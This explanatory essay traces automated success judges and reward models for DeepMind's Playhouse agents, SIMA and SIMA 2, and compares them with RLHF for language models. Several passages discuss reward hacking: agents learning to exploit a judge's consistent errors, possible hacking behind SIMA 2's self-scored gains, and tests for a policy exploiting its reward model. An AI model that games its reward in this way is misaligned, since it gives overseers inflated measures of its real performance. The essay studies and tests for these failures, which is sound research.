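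## Automated judges, from the 2020 evaluation model to SIMA 2

People had to rate every new Playhouse agent, and the team tried to automate this work from the start. In 2020 it trained a network, the *evaluation model*, to predict whether a rater would call an episode a success. The team hoped to use the model to compare agents and choose training settings. If it proved robust enough, they might also train agents directly to raise its score.

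### A judge trained only on people

The evaluation model received the setter's instruction and a video from the solver's viewpoint, sampled at intervals to reduce the number of frames. A ResNet and a transformer turned these into a single probability that the episode was a success. The team trained the model on raters' judgments of human solvers following instructions. Most of those episodes were successes, so the team balanced successes and failures in each training batch. The team also reused the task of matching videos with instructions, which improved the score used to choose between models by 3.4%.

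*Imitating Interactive Intelligence* reports that its evaluation model had a balanced accuracy of 82% on human episodes, but only 62% on episodes from the team's best agent. Guessing gives 50%, and additional human raters reached about 90%. Accuracy likely dropped because the model had not trained on any agent's failures, which probably differ from human ones. The 62% may be slightly too high, because the team had used episodes from two earlier agents to choose between trained models.

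Yet the same model was good at estimating how often each agent succeeded. Across a wide range of agents, a straight line relating its predicted success rates to the raters' accounted for 92% of the variation between agents ($R^2 = 0.92$). The line was also close to the one that perfect predictions would give.

### Accurate averages from unreliable verdicts

Suppose an agent succeeds in 600 of 1,000 episodes, and a judge passes 420 of the successes and 180 of the 400 failures. The judge reports 600 successes, the correct total, because the 180 failures it wrongly passed offset the 180 successes it missed. But 360 of its verdicts are wrong, and its balanced accuracy is 62.5%, almost the same as the evaluation model's on the best agent.

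This cancellation has to happen for every agent, and a judge with fixed error rates can't achieve that. If it passes a share $a$ of successes and a share $b$ of failures, an agent with a true success rate of $p$ gets a measured rate of

$$b + (a-b)\,p$$

In the example, $a = 0.70$ and $b = 0.45$, so an agent that succeeds 20% of the time would appear to succeed 50% of the time. A judge with the same $a$ and $b$ for every agent would still rank the agents correctly, but the line through its results would be only a quarter as steep as the line for perfect predictions. The evaluation model's line was about as steep as the line for perfect predictions, so the model must have made different errors with different agents, passing a smaller share of weak agents' failures.

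One plausible explanation is that the model responded partly to how competent an agent looked. An agent that bumps into furniture would then get few passes, and one that walks straight to an object and grabs it would get many, even if the object was wrong. In the extreme case, a judge could recognise each agent and pass a random share of its episodes equal to its success rate. That judge would have a nearly perfect $R^2$ but a balanced accuracy of 50%.

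A judge like that can be used to compare agents, but it makes a poor reward. Reinforcement learning compares attempts by the same agent, so the reward has to separate that agent's successes from its failures. If the judge gives 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, a real success scores $a - b$ more on average than a real failure. This gap equals twice the balanced accuracy minus one. At a balanced accuracy of 62.5%, the gap is 0.25, a quarter of what a perfect judge would give.

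If the judge's errors were random, the agent could make up for the weak signal with more attempts. Consistent errors are worse because the agent can learn to exploit them. For example, if the judge tends to pass any confident pick-up, the agent learns to pick things up confidently, and the judge's estimate of its success rate becomes inaccurate too. The $R^2$ of 0.92 doesn't rule this out, because it came from agents that had not trained on the model's scores.

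The team instead rewarded the 2022 agents using the IBT model, which had learned from agents' mistakes as well as people's.

### Flamingo in the Playhouse

The 2020 model had to learn what a duck looks like from Playroom recordings. By 2023, researchers could start from a *vision-language model*, a network that has already learned from a vast number of images and texts and can answer questions about pictures. In *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors*, Du, Konyushkova and colleagues (2023) tested whether this knowledge makes a better judge. They asked a three-billion-parameter version of DeepMind's Flamingo questions such as "Did the agent successfully place the cactus left of the sofa?"

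The researchers fine-tuned the parts of Flamingo that process images and connect them to text, and left its language network unchanged. The human labels came from ratings for the Standardised Test Suite and from interactions with people. All 546,887 episodes had instructions that required movement, and raters had marked when each success occurred. The researchers cut every episode into clips of about seven seconds and gave Flamingo eight frames from each. The correct answer was "yes" if the task was done by the end of the clip.

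At test time, an episode counted as a success if Flamingo answered "yes" to any of its clips, so the chance of a false positive grows with the number of clips. If Flamingo wrongly answers "yes" to 10% of clips, and its errors are independent, it will pass 27% of failed three-clip episodes. Short clips also leave out context. For a request to "bring me the banana which is in the pantry", the last clip may show a banana arriving but not where it came from.

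The comparison was with a detector that DeepMind designed for the test suite. It received the instruction, anything the agent had said, and 32 frames from across the episode. The table gives balanced accuracy on episodes that neither model had trained on.

| Test episodes | Purpose-built detector | Fine-tuned Flamingo |
|---|---|---|
| From the same sources as the training data | 80.6% | 83.4% |
| New agents, familiar tasks | 85.4% | 85.0% |
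| New agents, new tasks | 49.9% | 59.3% |

Human raters would score about 88%, since they don't always agree with each other. Without fine-tuning, Flamingo did little better than chance.

Both detectors judged new agents well when the tasks were familiar, which is encouraging because their scores are expected to be reliable only near their training data. The 2020 evaluation model did not handle new agents well. The obvious difference is that the later detectors trained on agents' attempts, although they also had different networks and newer data. The test did not include agents trained to raise the detector's own score, and such agents would tend to find its mistakes.

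New tasks were much harder. For example, the training data included requests to arrange objects in an arc or a triangle, while the test asked for a square. Another test instruction used the verb "hit", which never appeared in training. The purpose-built detector did no better than chance on these tasks. Flamingo's pretraining clearly helped, but at 59.3% accuracy, a real success would earn only 0.19 more than a failure on average, compared with 0.70 on familiar tasks. This is a serious weakness because setters in the Playhouse make up their own tasks. Flamingo is now several generations old, so the figure is a poor guide to what current models could do.

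The paper doesn't show whether Flamingo would have been a better reward than the IBT model, because the purpose-built detector was a different network from the IBT model and gave one verdict per episode. The researchers did not train a Playhouse agent with either detector. They trained a policy only for a robot arm, which imitated the demonstrations that the detector had accepted. They recommended studying the effects of false positives and false negatives before using such a model as a reward, and noted that running a large model throughout an agent's training would take a lot of computation.

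*Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards* (2023) computes rewards without asking questions. One network turns the agent's current view into a list of numbers, and another does the same for text. They are trained to give matching images and texts similar lists. To compute a reward, the program measures how similar the view is to a description of the goal and to several wrong descriptions, converts the similarities into probabilities, and applies a threshold to the goal's probability. One of the paper's tasks, "Lift", resembled a task in the Playhouse. This kind of reward seems better suited to lifting a duck, where one image can show success, than to hitting a candle with a pillow, where success depends on a movement.

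### SIMA did without a learned reward

DeepMind's next major agent for simulated worlds, SIMA (2024), followed instructions in the Playhouse, other research environments and commercial video games, mostly for tasks that take less than about ten seconds. *Scaling Instructable Agents Across Many Simulated Worlds* reports that the team trained it by behavioural cloning and also trained it to predict whether the goal had been completed. SIMA used none of the earlier judges, and the paper describes no reinforcement learning or learned reward.

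Every running copy of a commercial game needs a graphics processor, so the team could not run the hundreds or thousands of simultaneous copies that researchers often use for reinforcement learning. The games also keep running while the agent computes its next action.

The team found another way to make the agent follow instructions more closely. At each step, the program computes the agent's scores for the possible actions twice, once with the instruction and once without it. It then exaggerates the difference:

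$$\text{score} = \text{score}_{\text{with}} + \lambda\,(\text{score}_{\text{with}} - \text{score}_{\text{without}})$$

Suppose the agent gives "grab" a score of 1.0 when the instruction is to pick up the duck, and 0.2 when there is no instruction. With $\lambda = 1$, the final score is 1.8, so the agent becomes more likely to grab. This technique is called *classifier-free guidance*, and the agent did noticeably worse without it in the Playhouse and two other research environments. It needs no human judgments, but it can only strengthen what the agent has already learned to associate with an instruction, so it can't correct a clumsy grasp.

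The SIMA Team mostly went back to using programs and people to measure success. In the Playhouse and the other research environments, a program checked the state of the simulator. Many of these checks failed the agent as soon as it touched the wrong object, even if it went on to do the right thing, much like the lifting test of 2020. In No Man's Sky and Valheim, a program could read on-screen messages that report events such as collecting wood. For everything else, typically five people, each with at least 16 hours' experience of the game, rated each video. The 1,485 test tasks included requests such as "take the pitchfork from the person shoveling hay", which would be hard to check with a program.

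### Gemini as setter and judge

In late 2025, the SIMA Team again used a learned reward for SIMA 2, but did not train a network to provide it. The agent is a small version of Google's Gemini model, fine-tuned to play games with a keyboard and mouse. To let it improve in worlds it had not trained in, the team used a second Gemini model to set tasks and a third to judge the agent's attempts.

The setter proposes a task that looks achievable from the current state of the game, and can change the task as the agent plays. The team can also give the setter the agent's recent results so that it focuses on the agent's weak skills. The replayed and cloned setters of 2022 could not adapt to the agent in this way.

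After the attempt, the judge scores the video from 0 to 100 using a written rubric that covers whether the agent completed the task and how directly it did so. Unnecessary actions lower the score, and a score of 50 or more counts as success. The agent then trains on its own scored attempts, and the cycle repeats. The report doesn't specify how the scores are used in training.

People watched pairs of attempts at the same instruction and chose the more successful one. The team then adjusted the rubric's wording until the judge's scores agreed with a small set of these choices. Using the same instruction for both attempts avoided the "apples vs. oranges" problem of comparing whole Playhouse episodes.

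As in the Playhouse, comparisons don't determine the overall level of the scores, so they can't show whether 50 is the right pass mark. The report also doesn't include how often the judge agreed with people, so there is no figure to compare with the earlier judges' 62% and 85%.

### Improvement by the judge's own measure

The SIMA Team first tried this in ASKA, a game about building a Viking village that had been kept out of the agent's training. To separate the effect of practice from that of new tasks, the team used a fixed list of tasks, including gathering berries, opening a particular menu and extinguishing a campfire. At first, the agent scored above 50 on fewer than a quarter of them. After several rounds, it scored above 50 on all of them, and its average score was higher than that of people who had played ASKA for at least several hours.

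Those scores all came from the judge that had supplied the reward, so some of the rise could be reward hacking, as Schroeder and colleagues found with robots. SIMA 2 started out much more competent than those robots, and it visibly learned to extinguish a campfire, so at least some of the improvement was real. But the comparison with people is weak evidence, because the rubric rewards directness and a player who looks around first could lose points. The team already had people rate videos from other games, and could have had them rate ASKA attempts from before and after the practice.

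A second experiment in ASKA is more convincing because it measured progress in the game itself, which doesn't depend on the judge's rating of a video. This time the Gemini setter chose the tasks, focusing on skills needed to progress in the game. The agent initially struggled with ASKA's crafting menu but learned to use it after the setter concentrated on that skill. After the practice, people gave the agent instructions to see how far it could get from the start of a new game. It got much further than SIMA 2 had before the practice, and built a shelter within the hour allowed.

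The team also let SIMA 2 practise in worlds generated by Genie 3, a neural network that produces a navigable scene from a description and responds to the player's controls. These were urban scenes, with tasks such as looking for a lollipop in a sweet shop. The agent's scores, which again came from the same judge, rose on nearly all of these tasks, often by 25 points or more. They also rose on most of the test tasks in natural landscapes, such as walking to a red mushroom, although the agent had not practised there.

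Such a judge is probably most useful in Genie's generated worlds. The Playhouse simulator records where every object is, so a program can at least check simple tasks. A generated world gives the agent only images, so something has to judge success from them. These worlds are also becoming richer. *Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026) describes a successor with sound, more advanced physics and more natural human movement.

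### What people still supply

In ASKA and Genie, Gemini judged the agent's behaviour using a written rubric, whereas the Playhouse team had needed five million human marks to train its own reward model. Announcing SIMA 2, Google DeepMind (2025) emphasised that the agent could learn new games by playing on its own, without further human data.

But the agent could do this only because it had already learned from human demonstrations, which made up most of its training data. Some came from pairs of people playing as setter and solver, as in the Playroom. Without training on gameplay, the small Gemini model succeeded at 3.2% of the tasks with programmed checks, and the larger Gemini Pro at 7.0%. At such low success rates, the Interactive Agents Team's argument for starting with imitation still applies.

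Newer models can sometimes work without demonstrations if they are allowed to write code instead of pressing keys. In *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026) gave four general-purpose agents the goal of defeating the game's final dragon. The agents controlled their players through a programming library, wrote 2,783 programs, died 605 times and won after about 27 hours. This goal didn't need a learned judge because the game determines whether the dragon is dead, but a request to put a ball near a box has no built-in test.

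SIMA 2's main reinforcement learning, which came before any practice in ASKA or Genie, used programmed rewards rather than Gemini's scores. To reward answers to questions in that stage, the team had people suggest questions with correct answers for random screenshots from the recordings. The team also used programmed checks in the Playhouse, so the report doesn't directly compare a Gemini judge with the IBT model.

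The IBT model gives a reward at every step, while SIMA 2's judge gives one score for the whole video. The difference matters little for a short task like opening a menu, but on a task that takes several minutes, a single score doesn't show where the agent went wrong.

People also still judge whether SIMA 2 has succeeded at tasks in its training games for which the team can't easily write an automatic check. The team collects five independent ratings for each video of an attempt at these tasks.

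## What this work shared with the training of language models on human feedback

The SIMA Team took its judge from language-model research, and the Interactive Agents Team had drawn on the same field in 2022. Researchers had been using *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), the general name for training against a reward model fitted to human judgments, on language models since 2019, and the Playhouse paper cites their work. DeepMind posted the paper on 21 November 2022, nine days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, whose success made RLHF widely known, so one could easily conclude from the dates that the Playhouse agents had anticipated the method.

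### From agents to language and back

RLHF with deep networks began with agents, when Christiano and colleagues used it to train simulated robots and play Atari games. In November 2018, Ibarz and colleagues at DeepMind and OpenAI first trained an agent to imitate human demonstrations, then kept collecting human comparisons as it improved. This beat imitation alone in seven of nine games. The Playhouse work used most of the same method four years later.

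In September 2019, OpenAI's *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues) applied the method to GPT-2, a language model with 774 million parameters. Labellers read the beginning of a text and picked the best of four continuations. After 5,000 such choices about style, people preferred the fine-tuned model's continuations to the original's 86% of the time. Training on summaries used 60,000 choices and was less successful. The model learned to copy whole sentences from the article, perhaps because labellers were told to penalise inaccuracy and could quickly see that a copied sentence was accurate.

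A year later, in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) worked more closely with their labellers and used larger models. People preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with human feedback to human-written ones 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger, trained only by imitation, the figure was 43%.

*Imitating Interactive Intelligence*, the Playroom paper, followed in December 2020. It argued that the team should train its agents to imitate people first and improve them from human evaluation afterwards. Ibarz and colleagues had already trained agents in that order, and Stiennon and colleagues had done the same with language models. The paper listed using its evaluation model to "directly optimise agent parameters" as future work.

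Three language projects then appeared before the Playhouse paper. In March 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) presented InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 trained on the wide range of requests that customers submitted. In April, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) described an assistant built at the AI company Anthropic. In September, *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) presented DeepMind's dialogue agent, Sparrow, which was trained on both people's preferences between replies and their judgments of whether the agent had broken specific rules.

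The citations show that the influence ran from the language projects to the Playhouse work. *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* cites all of these language projects as earlier work. Ouyang and colleagues trace their method to simulated robots and Atari, and cite the Playroom paper as an example of models that follow instructions to navigate a simulated environment. A later paper on game agents, *Aligning Agents like Large Language Models* (Jelley, Cao and colleagues, 2024), places ChatGPT in a line of work running from the summarisation work through InstructGPT.

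The groups also shared people. Jan Leike co-wrote the 2017 and 2018 papers on agents and the InstructGPT paper, and the Playroom team thanked Leike for discussions. Soňa Mokrá worked on both the Playroom agent and Sparrow. The groups may well have exchanged ideas in conversation, but shared authors and acknowledgements don't show which ideas were passed on, or in which direction. Judging by the published record, earlier research on agents led to RLHF for language models, and the Playhouse team then drew on both.

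### The recipe part by part

The table compares the main parts of the method in one early agent, one language model and the Playhouse agent.

| Part | Atari agents (2018) | InstructGPT (March 2022) | Playhouse agent (November 2022) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Expert play | Internet text, then written demonstrations | Play between two people |
| Judgments | Which of two 1.7-second clips is better, mostly simulated | Rankings of four to nine replies to a prompt | Marks within one episode |
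| Reward model | Separate image network | Started from the model trained on demonstrations | Started from the cloned agent |
| Staying near the imitated behaviour | Continued training on demonstrations | KL penalty and continued training on the original kind of text | Continued cloning and a KL penalty on when to speak |
| Fresh feedback | Throughout training | Some, but mostly on imitation-trained models | Two rounds, for towers only |

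The Playhouse team started its reward model from a trained policy, as Ziegler and colleagues had done in 2019. Ziegler's team did so because a network that scores text has to understand it.

Imitation also had a similar weakness in both settings. Stiennon and colleagues argued that training a model to reproduce human text doesn't teach it that inventing a fact is worse than choosing the wrong synonym. In the Playhouse, imitation likewise gave a grasp no more weight than an idle step. Imitation doesn't have to include demonstrations of the task itself, however. Bai and colleagues did without them and relied on what their model had learned from ordinary text, together with a technique that works much like giving it a prompt.

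InstructGPT may have needed less feedback than the Playhouse agent because it started from GPT-3, which had already been trained on a large part of the internet, while the Playhouse agent had to learn what a duck is from the team's recordings. InstructGPT's labelled data covered about 13,000 prompts with demonstrations and 33,000 with rankings. The Playhouse raters placed more than five million marks, though a mark and a ranking are different units. The Playhouse team expected that starting from models trained on internet-scale data would greatly reduce the data it needed, and the SIMA Team later started from such a model.

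Some of the similarities were probably discovered independently. People had rated MIA more highly when the team trained it past the point where it best predicted new recordings. Ouyang and colleagues found the same with written demonstrations. Their model's predictions on new examples got worse after one pass through the data, but people rated the model more highly after further passes, so they trained it for 16. They credit a similar finding to an earlier language paper, not to the Playhouse team.

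Both groups also found that tasks with automatic scores were a poor substitute for the tasks people ask for. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on two large public collections of language tasks, and labellers preferred InstructGPT to the resulting models 78% and 79% of the time. They explained this partly by saying that such collections favour tasks that are easy to score, such as classification and question answering, which made up only about 18% of customers' requests. The Playhouse agent trained on six programmed checks failed on improvised instructions for much the same reason.

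A smaller similarity with Sparrow is the use of mismatched replies in training. Glaese and colleagues added a random reply from elsewhere in the data to every comparison, so that the reward model would learn to penalise off-topic answers. The Playhouse team swapped solvers' replies between episodes for a similar purpose. Sparrow came two months earlier, also from DeepMind, but the Playhouse team could easily have arrived at the technique by itself, because the Playroom agent had been learning from mismatched images and instructions since 2020.

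### Checks that the Playhouse reward model lacked

The language papers also contain tests that would have answered some of the open questions about the Playhouse agent, the simplest being a test of the reward model's accuracy. Ouyang and colleagues split their labellers into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the unfamiliar labellers' choices 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for labellers whose judgments they had trained on. The labellers agreed with each other only about 73% of the time, so these accuracies are better than they look. The Playhouse team published neither accuracy figures of this kind nor a rate of agreement between labellers.

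Bai and colleagues tested whether a policy was exploiting its reward model. They split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, trained a policy against the first model, and scored the policy with both. The two scores stayed close for about 150,000 training samples. After that, the first model gave higher scores than the second, a sign that the policy was learning to exploit the first model.

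The Playhouse team could easily have trained a separate reward model on each half of its marked episodes, since each half would still have contained more than 180,000. A second reward model isn't a complete safeguard, because the same raters marked both halves and the two models can make the same errors. But it would still have exposed errors that only one of them made.

The language researchers also varied the sizes of the policy and reward model separately. Ouyang and colleagues used reward models with 6 billion parameters even for a policy with 175 billion, partly because training the largest reward models could be unstable. Bai and colleagues trained policies of several sizes against a reward model with 52 billion parameters, and concluded that larger reward models were more robust. By early 2022 it was therefore practical to train a small language policy with a large reward model, whereas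 the Playhouse researchers always scaled the agent and reward model together.

The evidence on fresh feedback is more mixed. Ziegler and colleagues trained one summarization policy with feedback collected during training and another with feedback only on the original model. Labellers preferred the first 71% of the time, but fresh feedback made no difference on the style tasks. Bai and colleagues updated their reward models and policies roughly every week and found that this significantly improved the assistant. They supported this result with an experiment that held the amount of data fixed, which the tower experiment did not do.

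### One reply or five minutes

Researchers can have a language model write as many replies to a prompt as they want, and every reply starts from exactly the same situation. This is why comparison works so well for text. InstructGPT's labellers read a prompt once and ranked between four and nine replies. A ranking of $K$ replies contains

$$\binom{K}{2} = \frac{K(K-1)}{2}$$

comparisons, so four replies give 6 and nine give 36. The Bradley-Terry penalty then applies to each of them.

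Comparisons between replies to the same prompt overlap, since each reply appears in several. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the comparisons into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass. They fixed this by processing all the comparisons from a prompt together. The Playhouse comparisons overlap far more, because all the pairs in an episode come from a handful of clicks.

The two kinds of training also differ in when the reward arrives. In Stiennon and colleagues' work, a summary contained fewer than 48 tokens. Each token was one decision, and the policy received a single reward for the finished summary, without discounting. Similarly, in InstructGPT's training, the policy replied to a prompt and received a reward, and the episode ended.

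A language model trained to write summaries receives one reward for the whole summary. That reward covers everything that matters about the result but doesn't show which word spoiled it. The Playhouse agent received a reward after every decision, which could identify the moment when it dropped the duck. Later rewards were heavily discounted, however, so the final state of the room had almost no influence on what the agent learned to do at the start.

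Dialogue agents more closely resembled the Playhouse agents because they also had to deal with a second person. According to Glaese and colleagues, the Anthropic team trained its assistant on single replies that continued recorded conversations. This is the nearest language equivalent of setter replay. It avoids the main weakness of setter replay because the episode ends with the reply, before the recorded person would have to react to something unexpected.

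Glaese and colleagues had Sparrow write the user's side of the conversation as well as its own. Sparrow added acceptable statements to the conversation and continued from there, up to 12 statements. This resembles the Playhouse experiment with learned setters, except that Sparrow also received preference rewards for its statements as the user, while the Playhouse setters were frozen clones.

Each statement by Sparrow, a dialogue agent, was a separate episode with its own reward. If Sparrow asked a useful question, it was rewarded only for how much people would like the question, not for the better answer it could give two turns later. The Playhouse agent learned in episodes with several instructions, as in training over many turns, but its horizon for counting future rewards was much shorter than the time a typical instruction took, so it learned little from the long-term results of its actions.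 The Playhouse paper warns that both its agents and the dialogue agents may struggle with preferences about long-term results.

### The language-model recipe in a console game

In 2024 Jelley and colleagues at Microsoft Research applied the full procedure for training language models to an agent in a 3D game. They name the Playhouse paper as one of the two closest to their own, so its influence is documented in this case. But they took both the procedure and their paper's title from work on language models.

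The game was *Bleeding Edge*, in which two teams of four fight on a group of islands. Each player starts on a small island and must reach one of three jump pads, each of which throws the player onto a different part of the main island. The researchers wanted an agent that always chose a particular pad. Reaching a pad takes a good player about ten seconds, but an agent acting at random almost never leaves the starting area.

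The researchers first trained a transformer with 103 million parameters to imitate 9,875 hours of ordinary play. The model received images and produced controller actions, as a language model receives text and produces the next token. This agent reached one of the three pads in 56% of attempts. The researchers then fine-tuned it on 300 successful runs, 100 for each pad, which raised the figure to 89%.

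An agent trained on those 300 successful runs alone failed about twice as often. If it missed the pad, it ran into the wall behind and kept running. The agent with broader training sometimes turned round and tried again. This is anecdotal, but an agent that only imitates perfect demonstrations has no chance to learn this kind of recovery, because none of them shows what to do after a miss.

A program compared whole runs to train the reward model. It ranked the chosen pad above the others, any pad above none, and faster runs above slower ones. Comparing whole runs was reasonable because every run had the same goal. The reward model was a small network that used the fine-tuned agent's internal representations. After about 100 comparisons, it could predict more than 90% of the program's preferences on new runs. The researchers estimated that a person could provide that many comparisons in less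 than an hour.

At every amount of data, reward models that used random projections of the images did worse than those that used the agent's representations. This supports the Playhouse team's decision to start from the cloned agent, a decision they never tested separately. But this was a rather easy test, because a random projection can't learn to recognise anything and the agent's representations also included about three seconds of history. Training an image network from scratch on the same comparisons would have been a stricter one.

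Reinforcement learning then worked well for the left pad but poorly for the right one. After 9,600 episodes, about a day of play, the agent trained to reach the right pad still did so only about 40% of the time. The cause was the earlier fine-tuning. Half of all episodes began at starting points on the right-hand side, but these accounted for only 1% of the fine-tuned agent's successful runs to the right pad. The agent so rarely earned the full reward in these episodes that there was almost nothing to reinforce.

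The researchers addressed this problem by adding more imitation before reinforcement learning began. They scored the training runs with the reward model and had the agent clone the best 20%. With this extra stage, which they called *preference fine-tuning*, the agent learned to reach either pad almost every time within the same budget.

The experiment shows that the method used to train language models can also work for an agent that plays a commercial game from pixels. It was a much smaller test than the Playhouse, with one short task and no instructions, and the preferences were free of human error. The researchers needed no KL penalty, probably because they adjusted only the last part of the network, so an agent whose whole network changes may still need one.

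### Judging the steps

The Playhouse raters judged intermediate steps, while the reward models for InstructGPT and its predecessors scored whole replies. In this respect the Playhouse work seems ahead of its time. Language researchers soon applied the same idea to reasoning and called it *process supervision*, as opposed to *outcome supervision*, which trains on the final result alone.

Uesato and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind compared judging each step of a solution with judging only the final answer in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, which appeared four days after the Playhouse paper. On school mathematics problems, the two methods led to similar numbers of wrong answers, and judging only final answers required fewer labels. Because a model can reach the right answer through faulty reasoning, the researchers needed either judgments of the steps or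 a reward model that imitated such judgments to get the reasoning right too. Their best system cut the share of correct answers with faulty reasoning from 14.0% to 3.4%.

For OpenAI's *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman et al., 2023), labellers marked about 800,000 steps of mathematical solutions as positive, negative or neutral, labels similar to the Playhouse marks. A reward model trained on these labels then picked the best of many solutions to each problem. It chose a correct one for 78% of the problems, against 72% for a reward model trained on final answers. Unlike the Playhouse team, which trained its agent by reinforcement learning, the researchers used the reward model only to select solutions, not to train the model that wrote them.

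The two kinds of step score are also combined differently. Lightman and colleagues multiplied the probabilities that each step was correct. A solution with ten steps at 0.98 each scores 0.82, but if one of those steps falls to 0.1, the score drops to 0.08. Multiplying suits a proof, because one false step invalidates it. The Playhouse utility adds up gains and losses, so a solver that drops the duck can recover the loss by picking it up again.

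The two papers appeared four days apart, too close together for one to have shaped the other, and the Playhouse team had its own predecessors in TAMER and reward sketching. The papers' resemblance is better explained by a problem they shared, which is that a single judgment of a long attempt gives little indication of what went wrong.

Step-level rewards have since had a mixed record in language models. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek listed them among its unsuccessful attempts in *DeepSeek-R1*, the paper describing its reasoning model. The team found it hard to define a step in general reasoning or judge whether one was correct, and warned that using a model trained to judge steps would encourage reward hacking. To train its model to reason, DeepSeek relied mainly on programmed checks of the final answer, which work for mathematics and code.

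Researchers have kept working on step-level rewards for language models that act as agents, often without human labels. Choudhury (2025), in *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents*, estimated the value of a step by letting the agent continue from it several times and recording the outcomes. For example, if an agent finishes its task in three of eight attempts started before it picks up a mug, and in six of eight started afterwards, picking up the mug raised its estimated chance of success from 37.5% to 75%. Small models trained this way beat much stronger general-purpose models on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks played in text.

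This method would also give credit for taking the blue book off the tower, provided that the agent usually goes on to rebuild the tower. But it needs a way to recognise success at the end, which ALFWorld has and most Playhouse instructions lacked. Where no program can recognise success, researchers may still need people to judge individual steps.
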